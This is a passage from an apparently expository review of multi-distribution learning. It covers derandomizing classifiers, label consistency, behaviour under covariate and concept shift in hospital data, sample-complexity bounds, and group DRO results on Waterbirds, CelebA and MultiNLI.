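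The previous section's example of patients a and b comes from their paper and shows rounding ruining a calibrated predictor. Calibration there depends on mixing both types at each predicted risk, and rounding destroys the mixture. Each type makes up half the population, so a learner could easily estimate its risk directly. This suggests splitting the inputs as in Algorithm 1, with direct estimates for common inputs and rounding for rare ones.

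Such a split takes too many samples. The multicalibration error adds up absolute values over about 1/ε predicted risks, each of which may be too high or too low. The union bound must therefore cover about 2^(1/ε) combinations of signs, which replaces the logarithm of k with a factor of about 1/ε. Rounding is then safe only for inputs with probability at most about ε³. Estimating a risk to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and among ε^(−3) samples only inputs with probability at least about ε appear that often. For ε = 0.1, neither method works for probabilities between 0.001 and 0.1. Closing the gap would take about ε^(−5) samples, or 100,000 instead of 1,000.

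Algorithm 1 avoids this gap because classification only requires finding the more likely label. If the two labels are almost equally likely, finding the more likely one takes many samples, but choosing the wrong one increases the error only slightly.

Noarov and Roth get a similar trade-off from confidence intervals. Their learner first counts how often each input appears in a sample and computes an interval for its risk. The interval has half-width about 1/√N_x for an input that appears N_x times, and it is [0, 1] for an input that appears at most once. The learner then builds a randomized predictor whose values at each input lie in or near that input's interval. An input with probability p appears about Np times among N samples, so rounding can change its contribution to the error by about p/√(Np). The square of this is p/N, and these squares sum to at most about 1/N over all inputs, however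 the probability is distributed. This construction requires changing the learner, whereas Algorithm 1 accepts the output of any randomized learner.

Their method also covers continuous inputs. They draw another m inputs, sort them (for instance by age, then by the first test result), and treat each gap between neighbours as a cell. Each cell gets one random seed between 0 and 1. Every input in the cell uses this seed to select a value from its own distribution of predictions, so two patients in the same cell may still get different predictions. Two new patients with different records fall into the same cell with probability at most 2/(m + 2), so the cells are small enough for the rounding errors to average out.

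Noarov and Roth prove this for a single distribution. Rounding only requires each cell to have a small probability under every source, so building the cells from samples of all k sources would probably extend Algorithm 1 to infinite input spaces that a computer can order.

### Fixed classifiers for many overlapping groups

Okoroafor adapts this rounding to multi-group learning, where the family of groups may be infinite. If the family has VC dimension d_G and H has VC dimension d_H, the learner needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² samples and an ERM oracle that searches over pairs of a group and a classifier. Making the result deterministic takes about d_G/ε² additional samples and no additional oracle calls.

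The conversion closely resembles Algorithm 1. For each input that appears in a fresh sample, it estimates the difference between the expected losses of the two labels. When the loss is the error rate, this difference has size 2|β_x|. If the estimate is clearly different from zero, the algorithm fixes the better label, and it rounds the remaining inputs with one seed per cell. A union bound cannot cover infinitely many groups, so the VC dimension d_G replaces the ln k used for k hospitals. The analysis for infinite families comes from Okoroafor's companion paper, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, which also obtains deterministic multicalibrated predictors from about d/ε³ samples, where d is the VC dimension of the family of groups.

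As with the hash function, the fixed classifier takes longer to evaluate. If the learner trained on n samples, the randomized classifier evaluates n stored pairs of a group and a classifier for each prediction, while the fixed one evaluates n² pairs to compute the exact probability of each label.

These results do not conflict with the hardness theorem, because multicalibration and multi-group learning both assume a single joint distribution of inputs and labels. Groups such as patients over 65 or patients with diabetes are selected from one population, and selecting patients by their records does not change the probability of disease given a record. If we treated each group as a source, the sources would therefore be label-consistent, unlike the pairs of hospitals in the hardness proof.

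## What the results mean when the data shift

Larsen and colleagues name two applications of multi-distribution learning. One is min-max fairness, which minimizes the error on the worst-off group. The other is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model for the worst of several groups so that it still works when their proportions change. Their paper reports no experiments and does not discuss what happens if the data change after training, but some consequences follow from the theorems.

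### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose a fixed classifier f meets goal (1) for k hospitals and then serves patients from all of them, with a share λ_i of the patients coming from hospital i. Its error on this mixture is

Σ_i λ_i·er_{D_i}(f) ≤ max_i er_{D_i}(f) ≤ OPT + ε,

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The bound holds for all possible shares, including ones that nobody expected during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the other end. They want a model that does well on the worst mixture of groups, and they note that some worst mixture always consists of a single group.

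As an example, take three hospitals with OPT + ε = 5%, one classifier that meets goal (1), and another that minimizes the error on pooled data, most of it from hospital A:

| Error rate | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Shares 60/30/10 | Shares 10/10/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for the worst hospital | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Classifier for the pooled data | 1% | 2% | 20% | 3.2% | 16.3% |

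The second classifier is better until hospital C's share grows. Such changes can be unplanned. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they had, and the groups' proportions may change as clinical practice evolves.

The bound does not cover a fourth hospital whose patients are not a mixture of the first three. If 1% of the patients at each of the three hospitals have a certain record, the classifier may be wrong about all of them and still meet the 5% bound. At a hospital that treats only such patients, its error would be 100%. In practice, the drop in performance at a new hospital varies a lot. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) evaluates AI agents that build medical prediction models. On a sepsis task, the models kept only 41–63% of their score at a new hospital, while on the intensive-care data set eICU they kept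 nearly all of it.

A randomized classifier F that meets (2) has the same guarantee for mixtures on average, provided that the hospitals draw a new classifier for every patient, which means that identical patients may get different diagnoses. If they draw one classifier and keep it, its error can rise sharply when the mix later changes. In the earlier example with 100 hospitals, the classifier h_i is wrong about every patient at hospital i and right about everyone else. When the hospitals have equal shares of the patients, both h_i and F err on 1% of them. If hospital i's share grows to 50%, the error of h_i rises to 50%, while F still errs on 1%.

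If the mixture is fixed before the classifier is drawn, then by Markov's inequality the classifier's error on that mixture is at most 2(OPT + ε) with probability at least one half. The earlier bound has an additional factor of k because it holds for every mixture at once.

### Covariate shift and changing labels

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but each input keeps the same distribution of labels, from concept shift, where the labels of given inputs change. Label consistency means that any two sources differ only by covariate shift, so Larsen and colleagues can efficiently remove the randomness in this case. One fixed rule, which gives every record its more likely label, then has the lowest possible error at every hospital. The learner may lack the data to find this rule, but lowering the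 error at one hospital does not require raising it at another.

The paired hospitals in their hardness proof are an extreme case of concept shift.

If the hospitals agree on the risk for each record, changing the mix of patients doesn't change that risk. Suppose instead that 60% of patients with a certain record have the disease at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. If half of the patients with this record come from each hospital, the overall risk is 40% and the better label is −1. If 90% come from hospital A, the risk is 56% and the better label is 1. A fixed classifier has to give the record the same label in both cases.

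### Whether hospitals agree in practice

Even when the disease is the same everywhere, one hospital might record borderline cases as diabetes and another might not. Patients with the same blood sugar would then get different labels.

A missing variable has a similar effect. Suppose that, among patients with the same record, smokers have the disease with probability 60% and non-smokers with probability 20% at every hospital, but the record does not include smoking. If 80% of these patients smoke at one hospital and 25% at another, their overall risk is 52% at the first and 30% at the second. Even the more likely label then differs between the hospitals, which violates the weaker condition that Algorithm 1 needs. Adding smoking to the record would restore label consistency.

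In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a real case of disagreement. They studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, its accuracy fell by 6.1%. Their tests detected subgroups with large losses from covariate shift and from a change in outcomes among patients with the same records. The number of emergency visits stood out in both tests, and the researchers learned that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer detected a significant loss in any subgroup.

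Monitoring the inputs alone would not reveal every such problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) points out that a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged is in principle undetectable without labels. Algorithm 1 draws labelled samples from every hospital but does not compare them.

A simple safeguard would be to test the finished classifier on new patients from each hospital. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) patients per hospital are enough to estimate all k error rates to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 per hospital. The test would show that the conversion had failed somewhere, but not repair the classifier.

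### Adding the hospital to the input

If the program is given each patient's hospital, it can use the pair (x, i) of record and hospital as the input. Hospitals then share no inputs, so no input can have conflicting label distributions at different hospitals. An input's label distribution is undefined at a hospital where the input never occurs, a problem that *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) examines for measures of concept shift. This does not matter here, because such inputs contribute nothing to that hospital's error.

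Label consistency therefore holds trivially, and Algorithm 1 applies. The classifiers in H don't have to use the hospital, so d, OPT and the number of samples stay the same. In the earlier three-input example, every fixed classifier misdiagnoses all the patients at at least one of the six hospitals. A classifier that takes the hospital as an input can avoid all mistakes by outputting 1 where everyone has the disease and −1 where nobody does.

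The disadvantage is that patients with identical records may now get different diagnoses because they went to different hospitals. This may be unacceptable if, for example, the sources are ethnic groups rather than hospitals. The classifier also has no rule for a new hospital, and it may rely on the hospital more than on the patient. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs.

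A classifier that takes the hospital as an input amounts to a separate classifier for each hospital, and the hospitals can still share data to learn them. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) studied how much data this takes under bounded label noise in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*. They assume that a single rule f* in H gives the more likely label for every record at every hospital. For any given record at hospital i, the probability that a patient's label differs from the label f* gives is at most η_i, a known number below 1/2.

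With one source and noise well below 1/2, about d/ε samples are enough, so one might hope for (d + k)/ε with k sources. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this is impossible. If every label differs from f* with probability 1/4, any learner needs on the order of at least

d/ε + k·min{1/ε², d/ε}

samples. For d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 22,000, compared with 3,000 for (d + k)/ε. These figures ignore constants, and the theorem as stated requires d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, so it is informative about growth rates and not about practical sample sizes.

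The term k/ε² comes from testing classifiers at each hospital. Hanashiro and colleagues give an algorithm that pools the hospitals' data to learn a classifier that is good enough for at least half of them. It then tests the classifier at each hospital to identify those where it works, and repeats the process with the rest. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² patients per hospital. If d is smaller than 1/ε, learning each hospital's classifier separately takes fewer patients. The algorithm's sample size matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

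In the proof of the lower bound, f* always gives the same label, except possibly on some rare records at one hospital. Any hospital could be the exception, so the learner has to check them all. The hospitals in this construction are label-consistent because they share no records, so label consistency does not remove the need to check. When d is at least 1/ε, Algorithm 1 also needs about k/ε² extra samples, which do not change the order of the total, apart from logarithms.

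The lower bound also applies to learners that produce one classifier for all hospitals, since such a learner could give each hospital a copy of that classifier. Hanashiro and colleagues leave open whether their upper bound holds for these learners.

Montasser's later work with Haghtalab and Qiao studies the number of sampling rounds and uses the same notion of robustness, meaning low error on the worst of k known sources. Algorithm 1 would add only one round, because it draws the same number of extra samples from every hospital regardless of F.

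### Experiments on worst-group training

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words like "never" often accompany contradictions.

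The training method raises the weight of groups with high loss, much like the adversary in the game behind F. The accuracy on the worst group of test examples was as follows:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone did little on two of the data sets because large networks can memorize their training examples. Once the loss is near zero on every group, the worst group's loss is barely higher than the others'. Stopping training early prevents this, but it lowered the average accuracy of group DRO by 4.2 percentage points on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CelebA and 0.6 on MultiNLI. Early stopping did not help ordinary training, which then got only 6.7% of the worst group right on Waterbirds.

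Each run produces a single deterministic network, so there is no randomness to remove, but the network has no guarantee like (1). Sagawa and colleagues prove convergence of their training method only for convex problems, which do not include training neural networks. If the models in a mixture predict probabilities and the loss is convex, one could also average their predictions. The resulting deterministic predictor would have no higher loss than the mixture on any source. This does not hold for classification error, as the majority vote showed.

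The groups in these experiments cannot serve as an additional input, because a group such as "waterbird on land" reveals the label. The groups are label-consistent if every image clearly shows one kind of bird. An image too blurred to show which kind it is could occur in two groups with opposite labels, as in the hard problems of Larsen and colleagues.

More recent tests show that the gains depend on the data. Delzer and Bender used data sets with only eight training images in each of the smallest groups, and applied group DRO to networks that already relied on the misleading feature. In one test, tissue images from two hospitals differed in colour, and the hospital predicted the label 98% of the time. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9%. In a test on recognizing smiles, the misleading feature was a watermark, and group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.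 The validation data contained only two images from each of the smallest groups, which made it hard to choose good settings.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested a change that no mixture of the training groups covers. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original CelebA data. It fell to 59.8% when the blond men in the training data all lacked glasses and those in the test data all wore them, with the other groups unchanged. Their own method, which is also designed to handle limited changes within each group, reached 72.1% in the same test.
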